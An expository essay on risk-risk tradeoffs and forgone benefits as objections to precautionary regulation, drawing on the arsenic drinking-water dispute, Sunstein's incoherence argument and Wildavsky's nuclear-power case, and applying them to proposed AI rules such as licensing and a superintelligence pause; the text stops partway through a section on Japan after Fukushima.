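# Risk-risk tradeoffs and forgone benefits as objections to precautionary AI regulation

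## What precaution means and what its critics object to

Precautionary regulation restricts a product, substance or activity before anyone has shown that it does harm. It rests on the precautionary principle, the idea that lack of proof of harm is no reason to leave a possible danger unregulated. German environmental policy built on a forerunner of the principle, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s. The United Nations apparently became the first international body to recognize the idea, in the 1982 World Charter for Nature, and two decades later variations on it appeared in at least fourteen international documents. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), a long attack on the principle by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, traces this history.

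Much of the principle's appeal comes from past mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. People disregarded its danger to the lungs because science had not proved the link, and by the time the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

Critics answer that restrictions also harm people. A ban on one chemical may push people towards a worse one, and a slow drug agency may leave patients to die of a disease that a drug awaiting approval would have cured. These arguments developed in disputes over drinking water, nuclear power and medicines, and opponents of AI regulation now use them too.

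### Weak and strong precaution

The most quoted formulation of precaution is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It states that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. The principle applies only to grave threats and to measures worth their cost. Even then, a government may do nothing if it has a reason other than missing proof. This is weak precaution, the view that uncertainty alone should not block protective measures whose cost is reasonable.

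Hardly anyone objects to weak precaution. Sunstein calls it a truism, but a useful one, because some people do demand certainty before they will pay for protection. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps on global warming until it was certain to be a problem. For Sunstein, the practical task is to match the response to the evidence. Faint evidence might justify more research, somewhat better evidence might justify public disclosure of the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify actual controls.

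The Wingspread Declaration goes further than Rio. In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American organisation, brought together 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters in Wisconsin. Their statement, printed in full in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), contains neither of Rio's limits. It calls for measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if the harm would not be serious or irreversible, and it does not require those measures to be cost-effective. It also places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity instead of the public. SEHN objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims to prove what hurt them.

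Sunstein points out that everything depends on what the burden of proof requires a company to show. With enough testing, a company can often show that harm is unlikely, but it probably cannot show that harm will never happen. The Wingspread text leaves the standard open, but some advocates asked for the harder proof. Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2002 that where significant damage is possible, decision-makers should prevent the activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

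Strong precaution holds that a possible serious harm calls for strict controls, even at high cost, unless someone shows the activity to be safe. The harm must still be scientifically plausible, since nobody thinks one person's alarm should be enough to stop an industry. But the threshold for plausibility is low, and once it is met, the presumption is in favour of control.

Several readings fall between the mildest and the strictest. Richard Stewart (2002), in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, distinguished four versions, which Sunstein reproduces. The table applies them to an invented case, a new pesticide whose effects on children are uncertain.

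| Stewart's version | What it tells regulators | The pesticide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonpreclusion | Lack of certainty about a substantial harm does not rule out regulation | Limits on spraying near schools are possible while the studies still disagree |
| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which studies find or predict no harm | If a given residue on fruit has no visible effect, the legal limit is a fraction of that residue |
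| Best available technology | Require the best available controls, unless the activity's backers show that it poses no appreciable risk | Farmers may spray, but only with the cleanest equipment on the market |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity, unless its backers show that it poses no appreciable risk | No sales until the maker has made that showing |

Nonpreclusion is Rio's idea without the clause about cost. The technology and prohibition versions assign the burden of proof as in the Wingspread statement, and they are the two versions that Stewart rejects as unsound and bad for welfare. Stewart argues that uncertainty in itself does not justify precaution, but that regulators should consider society's aversion to large harms and the value of learning more before they allow a risky activity.

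The four versions differ in what triggers a response and in which tool regulators then use. Sunstein notes that one could write a version for every tool, including a mild one that only requires people who impose an uncertain risk to disclose what they know. How precautionary a country is also depends on the risk. Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been stricter about mad cow disease in beef and in donated blood.

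### Risks against risks

Most of the critics' vocabulary comes from *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener 1995), a collection of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. The danger a rule aims to reduce is its target risk, and a danger the rule creates or increases is a countervailing risk. When reducing the target risk raises a countervailing risk, regulators face a risk-risk tradeoff.

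Car airbags are one example. Wiener's *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998) cites a count published by the US road safety agency in 1997, in which passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children since the 1980s. A weaker airbag would kill fewer children but save fewer adults, so it would only shift risk from children to adults. An airbag that adjusted to the person in the seat would be safer for both. Graham and Wiener call such an outcome "risk-superior" and would rather regulators look for one than settle for a compromise.

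The tradeoffs fall into four types, depending on whether the new danger is of the same kind as the old one and whether it affects the same people.

| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Same people** | Risk offset: a ban on the sweetener cyclamate, over fears of cancer, sends consumers to saccharin, which tests also linked to cancer | Risk substitution: an aspirin eases a headache and upsets the stomach |
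| **Different people** | Risk transfer: an airbag saves an adult in a crash and kills a child in another | Risk transformation: police chase a suspect to prevent a crime, and their car hits a bystander |

In the lower row, some people bear a risk for the safety of others, which raises a question of fairness that the upper row does not. Mistakes are also easy to make there. Esty's review of the book, *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996), highlights its point that a regulator can readily overlook a danger that is spread thinly over many people or that falls under another agency. The people who bear that danger have no voice in the decision.

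Wiener thinks such examples show that countervailing risks are common, but that each needs its own study and some claims about them are surely exaggerated. When a rule has workers strip asbestos out of a building, for instance, its countervailing risk is only the amount by which that job is more dangerous than the work they would otherwise have done. Wiener also thinks it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm.

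Regulation can also have good side effects. Stricter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, meant to clean the air, also reduced accidental deaths and suicides from exhaust fumes. In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), Rascoff and Revesz call a reduction in a risk that the rule did not target an ancillary benefit. They argue that analysts of tradeoffs had counted the bad side effects of rules and ignored the good ones, which always tilted their results against regulation.

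### Four objections

Critics of precaution often run four objections together. The evidence that would support one of them may do nothing for the others.

One objection is that strong precaution contradicts itself. Sunstein argues that every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option. This is an objection to the principle rather than to any particular law. To establish it, a critic has to show that every option carries dangers plausible enough for the principle to apply, and that the people being criticized hold the strong version. A legislature that weighed the costs and then acted on incomplete evidence was relying on weak precaution, so the objection does not apply to it.

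The objection from countervailing risks rests on factual claims. The critic must show how the rule would create a new danger, estimate roughly how large that danger is, and show that it outweighs the reduction in the target risk plus any ancillary benefits. Even then, the critic may have shown only that the rule needs a better design, as with the airbag.

Forgone benefits differ from countervailing risks, though writers often mix the two. A forgone benefit is a good, such as lives saved, that people lose or receive late because a rule restricts a technology. Wiener draws a related distinction using hospitals. Some patients suffer because a treatment harms them, which would happen even if the treatment were free and unlimited, while others suffer because doctors and money went elsewhere. Regulation has both effects, since firms and households cannot spend the money they use to comply with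 a rule on their own health. This point is close to the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's argument that avoiding risk can make people less safe. Forgone benefits also differ from side effects in how the harm arises. Someone killed by a mandated airbag dies from something the rule introduced, whereas someone who dies for want of an unapproved drug dies of a disease that was already there, and nobody needs to have done anything to them.

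The line between countervailing risks and forgone benefits is not perfectly sharp. Wiener counts a ban on asbestos brake linings as a source of countervailing risk, and drivers do lose a protection they used to have. The distinction still affects how people judge, because they dislike a loss far more than they like a gain of the same size. Sunstein thinks this is one reason precaution is popular, since people see the harm from a new technology as a loss but give little weight to the cures it might have brought.

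A critic who blames a rule for the loss of a benefit has to show that the benefit was coming and that the rule, rather than high costs or technical problems, delayed it. The critic also needs a rough idea of how many people would have gained and how long they had to wait, to weigh against the harm the rule prevented. This evidence is hard to supply for AI. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, cites AI's help with vaccine development and with predicting the shapes of proteins as examples of benefits that restriction might prevent, but concludes that nobody can yet say whether forgoing AI's benefits would be worse than suffering its harms.

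The remaining objection is that restraint helps less careful rivals. If one company or country slows down, another may take the lead and run the same risks with fewer safeguards. In Graham and Wiener's terms this is a countervailing risk, but it depends on other people's decisions, so the evidence for it has to be about how they would act. The relevant questions are whether the rival would really press on, whether it is less careful or only foreign, whether the rule would slow the careful party enough to change who leads, and whether any agreement could bind both. The risk belongs to a wider class of dangers that *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper that runs from climate policy to AI, calls "reactive" because a technology or its operators may respond to regulation, for example by circumventing it.

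### The AI measures in dispute

The proposals for AI vary in strictness. The mildest would give developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, duties such as publishing a plan for managing severe risks and reporting serious incidents. Mandatory testing is stricter because someone must check a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it, and a bad result may delay or block its release. Under licensing, a company may not train or release a powerful model without a permit. A pause would stop the development of more capable systems, and some advocates want it to last until researchers can show that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, would be safe.

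On Stewart's scale, a duty to disclose barely goes beyond nonpreclusion, while a pause of that last sort is fully prohibitory. Licensing can fall almost anywhere between them, depending on what an applicant must prove. An objection that works against the pause may therefore have little force against a duty to disclose, even when the same critics raise it against both.

Timing makes the choice harder. A contributor to Harvard's JOLT Digest writes that lawmakers who act early may discourage discoveries, while those who wait may find the harm well under way. Both risks have grown since 2023, when the leading models mostly answered questions in a chat window. By late 2026, frontier models work as agents, complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and solve mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for decades. Such a system might speed up the search for new medicines,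 but it can also help an attacker break into computer networks, and developers' methods for controlling it remain imperfect. These advances make a mistake in either direction more serious, and regulators still have little information about which mistake is more likely.

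## Arsenic in drinking water and the argument that strong precaution forbids every choice

The charge that strong precaution contradicts itself comes mainly from Sunstein, who made it at length in the 2003 article and expanded it into a book, *Laws of Fear* (2005). *Precautions & nature* (Sunstein 2008) calls the principle "incoherent". Sunstein argues that the principle, taken literally, leads to no policy at all, whereas most critics of precaution object that it leads to bad policies.

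### The argument in steps

Sunstein's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Under strong precaution, nobody may take a step that carries a scientifically plausible possibility of serious harm unless someone shows that the step is safe. High cost is no excuse.
2. This applies to governments as well. Passing a regulation is a step, and so is declining to pass one.
3. If a government leaves a suspect activity alone, serious harm may follow.
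4. If it restricts the activity, serious harm may also follow, because people lose the activity's benefits, turn to a dangerous substitute, or grow poorer by paying for the rule.
5. Nobody can show that either course is safe, so the principle forbids both. A compromise carries some of each danger, and the principle forbids that too.

Ground-level ozone, for example, may damage people's health even at low levels and perhaps kill some of them, but there is also evidence that it reduces skin cancer and cataracts. Under a principle that requires protection before anyone has established the causes, regulators would have to both cut ozone and leave it at its current level.

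The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so a defender of strong precaution has to reject one of them. The defender might say that the principle governs companies and their products, not regulators' decisions. Sunstein would then ask why a death caused by a rule should count for less than a death caused by a chemical. Or the defender might say that the dangers of regulating are usually too small or too speculative to trigger the principle. That is a factual claim, and the arsenic dispute is a good test of it because so many people have quantified the effects at issue.

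This argument does not apply to weak precaution, which drops the opening premise. Sunstein approves of much weak precaution in practice, so his article does not support critics who object to the kinds he accepts. He calls the European Commission's guidelines of 2000 "generally quite sensible" because they call for proportionate measures and for weighing the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. He accepts "prudent avoidance", meaning low-cost steps against uncertain dangers. He also holds that a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention and a lot of money, and that the facts seem to justify aggressive controls on greenhouse gases.

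### Fifty parts per billion or ten

From 1975 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed up to 50 parts per billion of arsenic in tap water. In January 2001, in the last days of the Clinton administration, it issued a rule lowering the limit to 10. The Bush administration suspended the rule that spring. In an April poll, 56% of Americans rejected the suspension and 34% approved of it. One newspaper pointed out that Japan, Jordan, Namibia and Laos already had the stricter limit.

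*The Arithmetic of Arsenic* (Sunstein 2001) reports that the stricter limit would cost a little over $200 million a year and, on reasonable assumptions, might save as few as 5 lives a year or as many as 112. The cost per life saved therefore ranges from about $1.8 million to about $40 million, and the scientific evidence did not show which end was nearer the truth. Even the low estimate of lives saved varies, since the abstract of the same draft gives zero and *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein 2002), a shorter version of the argument, gives six.

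The range is so wide because analysts were unsure of arsenic's dose-response curve, which relates how much of a substance people take in to how many of them fall ill. Arsenic clearly causes cancer at high doses, but there was almost no direct evidence about the low doses in American tap water, so analysts had to extend the curve downwards by assumption. The EPA drew a straight line to zero, on which half the dose carries half the risk and no dose is entirely safe. If the body can cope with small amounts, the stricter limit saves far fewer people. According to a toxicology textbook that Sunstein quotes, models that all fit the existing evidence can differ 70,000-fold in the response they predict. Some toxic substances even appear to be beneficial at very low doses. If arsenic is one of them, a limit based on the straight line could cause illness, even though the line looks like the cautious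 assumption.

Putting a dollar value on the lives saved does not settle where to set the limit. Sunstein estimates that the annual benefits could be worth as little as $10 million or as much as $1.2 billion, so a competent industry lawyer could attack almost any new limit as too strict, and a competent environmental lawyer could attack it as too lax. He concludes that neither president was clearly wrong and that courts should have let either decision stand. He still considers cost-benefit analysis useful here because it showed where the disagreement lay.

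Leaving the old limit in place would cause perhaps 112 deaths a year. But Christine Todd Whitman, the head of the EPA, described a danger in tightening it. She said in a television interview that arsenic occurs naturally at 700 parts per billion and more in parts of the West and Midwest, and that the cost of removing it had forced some water companies to close. Their customers, she said, then dug private wells and drank water that was worse than before. In Graham and Wiener's terms this is a risk offset, the same kind of harm to the same people.

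A few households in that position could undo the gains of many others. If the risk rises in a straight line with the dose, someone whose supply drops from 50 parts per billion to 10 avoids 40 parts, while someone who moves from a supply at 50 to a well at 700 takes on another 650. That increase cancels the gain of about sixteen neighbours. But 700 is an extreme figure, and Whitman did not say how many people had switched or how much arsenic the typical well contained. Without those numbers, nobody can tell whether the effect would have been negligible or disastrous.

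The missing numbers hardly matter to the argument that strong precaution forbids every choice, since a plausible possibility of harm is enough to trigger the principle, but they matter a great deal to someone who has to choose a limit. Considering them also suggests ways to improve the rule. The law required a uniform national limit, and Sunstein wanted Congress to let the EPA concentrate on places where treatment would do the most good. Grants to small water companies would be another way to keep people from using unsafe wells. In the end the EPA kept the limit of 10 parts per billion, and water systems had to meet it from January 2006.

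### Deaths from the cost itself

Sunstein also argues that spending money on safety may cause deaths by making people poorer, because poorer people die younger on average. Unlike the problem with wells, this would apply to any expensive rule. People pay the $200 million through water bills, taxes or lower wages, and then have less for other things. Keeney (1994), in *Mortality Risks Induced by the Costs of Regulations*, lists ways in which this might kill: people spend less on safety and medical care, suffer stress when they lose a job, and smoke or drink more. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Arsenic and Old Politics* used the argument against the stricter limit, saying that its costs could force poor rural families to give up health care.

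The deaths would be statistical, so no one could ever name a victim. Researchers have tried to estimate them in two ways.

The direct way to estimate how many deaths an expenditure causes is to compare death rates at different incomes. Keeney (1990), in *Mortality Risks Induced by Economic Expenditures*, used existing data on income and mortality, assumed that lower income causes the higher death rates, and calculated how much lost income would lead to one additional death. The best-known estimate was one death for every $7.25 million. Keeney called the calculations illustrative, and Reason's *Regulation* (1992) reported only that regulatory costs of that size "could plausibly cost one life". Sunstein's article uses the figure to suggest that spending $200 million might lead to as many as thirty deaths.

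Critics attacked the method almost at once. In March 1992 officials at the White House budget office held up a workplace rule on air contaminants because its cost might kill more workers than the rule saved. Congress called two of them to testify, and its auditors objected that a correlation between income and mortality did not prove that one caused the other. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi 2017), though otherwise favorable to the method, reviews the problems. Illness makes people poor, which explains some of the correlation. Education may make people both richer and healthier. When one group of economists added more controls to a comparison between countries, the effect of income shrank to a tenth of its size and was no longer statistically significant.

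Windfalls are a better test, because they change people's incomes for reasons unrelated to health. The results are mixed. In American counties where a Native American tribe opened a casino, often a source of income for its members, deaths were 2% lower four or more years later. Swedish lottery winners showed no change in mortality in one large study and a lower chance of dying in another. Because of a quirk in the law, Americans born just before 1917 received larger pensions than those born just after, and they died at higher rates. Broughel and Viscusi think that income matters most in childhood and over long periods, which short studies of adults would miss. They may be right, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

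The indirect way avoids the correlation altogether. Viscusi (1994), in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria*, starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people accept for taking small risks. If 100,000 workers each want an extra $94 a year to take on a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, the group is valuing one life at $9.4 million. Suppose people also protect their own health until saving one more life would cost them about that much. If they put ten cents of each extra dollar into health, they must lose about $94 million of income before their health spending falls by $9.4 million and one of them dies. In symbols:

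income loss per death = value of a statistical life ÷ share of an extra dollar spent on health

Broughel and Viscusi applied the formula to 2015. Americans spent 10.9% to 17.8% of their income on health care, depending on what one counts, and their health spending rose by about 0.7% for each 1% rise in income. Multiplying these figures gives 7.6 to 12.5 cents of health spending per extra dollar of income. Dividing $9.4 million by those shares gives one death for every $75.4 million to $123.2 million. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021) updated the range to $83.1 million to $133.8 million for 2019, with a midpoint of $108.5 million.

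The same formula can produce a much lower figure. In *The Cost-per-Life-Saved Cutoff for Safety-Enhancing Regulations*, Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi (1999) got $15 million by including the effect of income on dangerous habits, such as smoking and heavy drinking. If poverty leads people to those habits, each lost dollar does more harm. Broughel and Viscusi left the habits out because later evidence was mixed. For instance, larger tax credits for low-paid Americans led to more smoking, and drug deaths rose at the start of the month, when people received their benefits. Viscusi co-wrote both sets of estimates, which differ by a factor of roughly three to five even after correcting for inflation.

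The table applies the estimates to the arsenic rule. The last column adjusts for inflation, assuming the $200 million is in roughly year-2000 dollars.

| Estimate | Lost income per death | Deaths a year from $200 million, at face value | Corrected for inflation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeney (1990) | $7.25 million (1980 dollars) | 28 | about 14 |
| Lutter and colleagues (1999) | $15 million (1990 dollars) | 13 | about 11 |
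| Broughel and Viscusi (2021) | $83.1 million to $133.8 million (2019 dollars) | 1.5 to 2.4 | 2 to 3.5 |

Sunstein therefore arrived at thirty deaths by comparing a figure in 1980 dollars with a cost from two decades later. Correcting for inflation roughly halves the number. Keeney's estimates were lower than $7.25 million when poorer families bore more of the costs, which would raise the number again. The distribution of costs may well matter here. One study that Sunstein cites found that a loss of wealth does twice as much damage among the poorest fifth of the population as among the richest fifth, and his preliminary analysis suggested that people well below the median income would bear the heaviest costs of the arsenic rule.

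Suppose the stricter limit saves only five people a year. By Lutter and colleagues' estimate, its cost would kill about eleven, so the country would be safer without it. By Broughel and Viscusi's estimate, its cost would kill two or three, so the rule would still save more people than it killed. If the limit saves 112 people a year, it saves far more than it kills on any of these estimates. The rule would therefore cause more deaths than it prevents only if its benefits were near the bottom of their range and the cost per induced death were also low. Both could be true at once, but a critic would have to argue for each.

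A rule can pass this test and still be a poor use of money. The $9.4 million value of a life is roughly $7 million in 2000 dollars, so the arsenic limit would justify its cost only if it saved about 29 people a year. This ordinary economic objection to expensive rules sets a stricter test than the claim that such rules cause deaths, and it doesn't depend on that claim.

In 2000, Hahn, Lutter and Viscusi examined 24 federal regulations using a cutoff of $15 million per life saved. They estimated that most of the regulations failed even the easier test because they increased deaths, although the 24 together reduced deaths. Far fewer would fail at a cutoff near $100 million. By the EPA's average figures, which are highly uncertain, the nine air pollution rules that Broughel and Viscusi examined cost between $200,000 and $24 million per life saved.

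Sunstein claims only that reasonable people believe in the link, not that anyone has demonstrated it, and he does not endorse any of the estimates. That claim is enough to turn strong precaution against itself, since the principle tells regulators to act on plausible but unproven dangers, though it does not show that the arsenic rule was a mistake.

### Why the principle seems to give advice

Sunstein argues that many people find strong precaution useful, even if it rules out every option, because they apply it to some risks and overlook others. He says five habits of mind determine which risks they overlook.

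The first is loss aversion, the habit of giving losses more weight than gains of the same size. It goes with a dislike of the unfamiliar. People tolerate tens of thousands of road deaths a year but worry about new chemicals and new foods.

The next is a belief that nature is benevolent. In one survey, most members of the public thought natural chemicals were safer than manufactured ones, and most toxicologists disagreed. Arsenic is a counterexample, since it gets into the water naturally in many places.

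The third habit is the availability heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people know that arsenic is a poison, if only from the film *Arsenic and Old Lace*, but it takes some thought to see that a stricter limit might lead a family to drink from an unsafe well.

In probability neglect, by contrast, people hardly consider the odds at all. The psychologists Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. When the outcome was losing $20, the typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When it was a painful electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10. Sunstein found a similar effect with arsenic. When he described the cancer deaths in gripping detail, a tenfold change in the risk made less difference to what people would pay.

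The last is system neglect, a failure to consider the side effects of a change. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in a computer-simulated region. Many, including highly educated people, produced calamities. They added cattle and forgot about overgrazing, or drilled wells without considering the effect on the food supply. In New York in 1993, parents demanded that the city remove asbestos from its schools, where a child's risk of cancer from it was about a third of the risk of being struck by lightning. When the work kept the schools closed for weeks, the parents changed their minds.

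These habits could explain misplaced fear, but most could equally explain misplaced calm about a new danger. People can't remember examples of something that has never happened. People on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood, and demand for earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake and then fades. Sunstein says that availability leads to neglect as well as to excessive fear, and he grants that people are short-sighted, too optimistic, and inclined to talk themselves out of worrying about a risk they live with. Dörner's results apply equally to a company that launches a product without following its effects and to a regulator who bans it. Loss aversion can also work against precaution, because once people have come to rely on a technology, taking it away is the loss.

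Distrust of unfamiliar and unnatural things does push people towards caution. But Sunstein notes that people react most strongly when a danger is both new and easy to picture, as the sniper shootings around Washington were in 2002. A danger that is new but hard to picture may get little attention. So the psychology gives no general reason to think that the public overrates novel risks, and anyone who claims that it overrates a particular one needs evidence about that case.

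In a hostile Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of another Sunstein book, *Risk and Reason*, a philosopher whose work Sunstein had criticized objects that experts make the same mistakes when they lack data on how often something happens. The reviewer adds that laypeople and experts often disagree for reasons unrelated to probability. People may distrust the government's estimates, or think it unfair that a factory's neighbours carry a risk without full compensation. On that view, a parent who wants poisons out of the water may understand the odds and be making a point about responsibility. This is a fair correction, although it applies better to factory waste than to naturally occurring arsenic.

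### Can the principle be repaired?

One reply appeals to the ancillary benefits that Rascoff and Revesz accused analysts of ignoring. A town's arsenic treatment plant may also remove other contaminants. Preventing cancers spares families medical bills and lost wages, and if poverty causes deaths, the money they keep prevents some of them. An accurate estimate of the rule's effects has to include these benefits, and some rules that look dangerous would then look safe.

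Sunstein concedes the point in a footnote without weakening his argument. Ancillary benefits strengthen the case for regulating, but they don't remove the possible harms of regulating, and the strong principle forbids any step that might cause harm. Rascoff and Revesz's reply therefore addresses critics who rely on counts of deaths rather than on logic.

The philosopher Daniel Steel defends the principle itself, most fully in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He says that any usable version has to specify how serious the possible harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what precaution follows. The precaution must also be proportional, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. Consistency requires that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires that, among consistent precautions, regulators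 prefer the less costly.

Climate change shows how this is meant to work. Suppose the rule is to restrict any activity with a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe. Burning fossil fuels without limit meets that condition. Gradual emissions cuts have costs and will leave some people worse off, but the rule does not forbid them unless somebody can describe a plausible route from those cuts to catastrophe. Without such a route, the argument for paralysis fails, because it requires the harms on both sides to reach the threshold and only those of unlimited burning do.

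The arsenic case is much harder for Steel. The stricter limit would prevent between a handful and about a hundred deaths, but its costs might cause between two and thirty. Any threshold low enough to count the deaths prevented would probably also count the deaths caused. One could demand better evidence, since the evidence that arsenic causes cancer is certainly better than the evidence that higher water bills cause deaths, but experts could not measure arsenic's effect at the relevant concentrations of 10 to 50 parts per billion. Sunstein's argument is strong in this case, and regulators have little choice but to compare the estimated deaths prevented and caused.

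A critic can also object that Steel's test is too easy to pass, because regulators who are free to choose the threshold can set it just high enough to exclude the harms they would rather ignore. To prevent this, they would need to fix the threshold in advance and apply it even when they dislike the result. Sunstein agrees that the principle can be amended to escape paralysis, but objects that it then looks more and more like ordinary weighing of one danger against another. That seems right about arsenic. It is less obvious for catastrophes, where a threshold requires regulators to treat some outcomes as a separate category, and *Laws of Fear* itself proposes a separate principle for catastrophic risks.

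In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), Thomas Boyer-Kassem argues that nobody has shown the principle to be incoherent. He is responding to a more formal argument than Sunstein's, which the philosopher Martin Peterson published in 2006. Peterson took precaution to mean preferring the act less likely to bring about a fatal outcome, and proved that no decision rule could combine this with several conditions that seem sensible. One of those conditions, roughly, is that people can trade a small enough change in the chance of disaster against a change in ordinary goods.

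Boyer-Kassem rejects that condition as a general requirement, because some goods may have no common measure. He also argues that Peterson handles uncertainty too narrowly, by relying on comparisons of likelihood that may not be available, and that Peterson's formula poorly captures what advocates of precaution mean. If he is right, a coherent version of the principle remains possible, but he only conjectures this and does not develop one. His article also does not defend the crude form of the principle that Sunstein attacks, which has a low threshold and no exemption for the dangers of regulating.

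### Which versions fail

Sunstein's argument refutes strong precaution as a universal rule, one that covers any plausible serious harm from any source and requires proof of safety before anyone may proceed. Stewart's prohibitory version fails if a government applies it to everything, including its own bans. The version that requires the best available technology fails in the same way whenever the required equipment has dangers or large costs of its own. The logical objection does not apply to a margin of safety for one substance, though Sunstein warns that adding margins on top of one another may push people towards worse products. Neither the objection nor the warning applies to nonpreclusion or to any rule based on a comparison of the dangers on both sides.

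The argument doesn't apply to most proposals for regulating AI. Duties to publish a safety plan or report serious incidents do not presuppose that every possible harm must be prevented. Testing and licensing rules could in principle require proof that a model will never do harm, and the argument would then apply, but it doesn't apply to a rule that requires developers to keep a particular danger below a stated level. Critics can still say that such laws cost too much or achieve too little, but they need figures to show this, as they did with arsenic.

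The *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, comes closest to the prohibitory version. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build it. But the statement covers only one technology, and its signatories need not believe that society should stop every activity that might cause serious harm, so they do not contradict themselves merely by signing.

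They would be inconsistent if they defended the ban with a general rule that also condemned it. A rule against anything that might lead to many deaths does condemn the ban, since superintelligence might have cured diseases that will now go on killing people. If the rule covers only threats to humanity's survival, the lost cures don't count against the ban, however many people they would have saved. That rule could still condemn the ban if the ban itself might plausibly endanger humanity, for example by leaving development to someone less careful, or by withholding a technology that people would need to survive some other threat.

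## Nuclear power and the argument that avoiding risk makes people less safe

Aaron Wildavsky's argument against strong precaution is empirical, whereas Sunstein's is logical. Wildavsky argued that a society that tries hard to avoid risk ends up less safe than one that accepts some accidents and learns from them. He first made this case in "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", a 1979 essay in *American Scientist*, and later in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*.

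On 28 March 1979, just after the essay appeared, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. Four days later Wildavsky wrote to the magazine to explain why the accident had not changed his mind. His letter, *Trial Without Error* (1979), briefly states his position.

### Trial and error

People usually learn by trying something, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. Wildavsky thought that opponents of nuclear power wanted to replace this with "trial without error", a rule that nobody may try anything without a guarantee against mistakes. Nobody can give that guarantee for a new technology, because the list of accidents to rule out is endless. He wrote that the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

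He also thought the rule would leave technologies more dangerous than they need to be. The first version of a technology is rarely reliable. Engineers discover its faults in use and fix them in the next version, so if nobody builds the first, the faults stay undiscovered.

The cost of proving safety also does harm, because small firms cannot afford it and only a few large organizations are left to run the technology. These organizations all take the same precautions. If they have overlooked a hazard, it will harm all of them at once, after they have spent on prevention the money they would need to recover.

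Wildavsky argued that people who err on the side of caution count the caution twice, because a proper risk assessment already weights the probability of each outcome by how bad it would be. This is right if the assessor trusts the probabilities, but if they are guesses, a safety margin can be a reasonable allowance for the chance that they are wrong.

### Anticipation and resilience

Wildavsky distinguished two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected trouble after it happens and to come out of it better prepared. A vaccine against a known disease is an example of anticipation, while resilience is more like a hospital that can treat illnesses and injuries nobody predicted.

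He wanted a balance of the two, and conceded that leaving everything to resilience would overload people's ability to respond. In the letter he proposed guarding only against the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they came. For energy, this meant using a variety of sources. He considered solar power highly desirable, but thought a change in the climate might disrupt it, in which case nuclear power could fill the gap. He would also want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry.

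*Searching for Safety* sets a stricter test, in which anticipation makes sense when people can predict and verify a danger and the remedy is itself fairly safe, as with most vaccines. When the danger is speculative and the remedy does harm, Wildavsky preferred resilience, because nobody can know which of the many possible dangers will turn out to be real.

The two tests give different answers for a danger that would be terrible but is hard to predict, which roughly describes a severe reactor accident. The letter includes such a danger among the few evils worth guarding against, while the book would rely on resilience unless the remedy were cheap and safe.

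Resilience also requires resources, and the book relies on the claim that richer societies are safer. This is hard to dispute over the long run, since rich countries have largely got rid of famine and plague. It is less clear that a rich country becomes safer by growing a little richer. When the book came out, people in Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada. The same doubt applies to estimates of deaths caused by regulatory spending.

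### Japan after Fukushima

Wildavsky asked critics of nuclear power what they were comparing it with. Two countries have since provided unusually good evidence for that comparison, because they closed reactors quickly and for reasons unrelated to cost.

In March 2011 a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Within 14 months the country had stopped all nuclear generation, which had supplied over 30% of its electricity. Power companies made up most of the loss by importing fossil fuels and restarting old coal, gas and oil plants. The share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from 62% to 88% in four years, and electricity prices rose with it.

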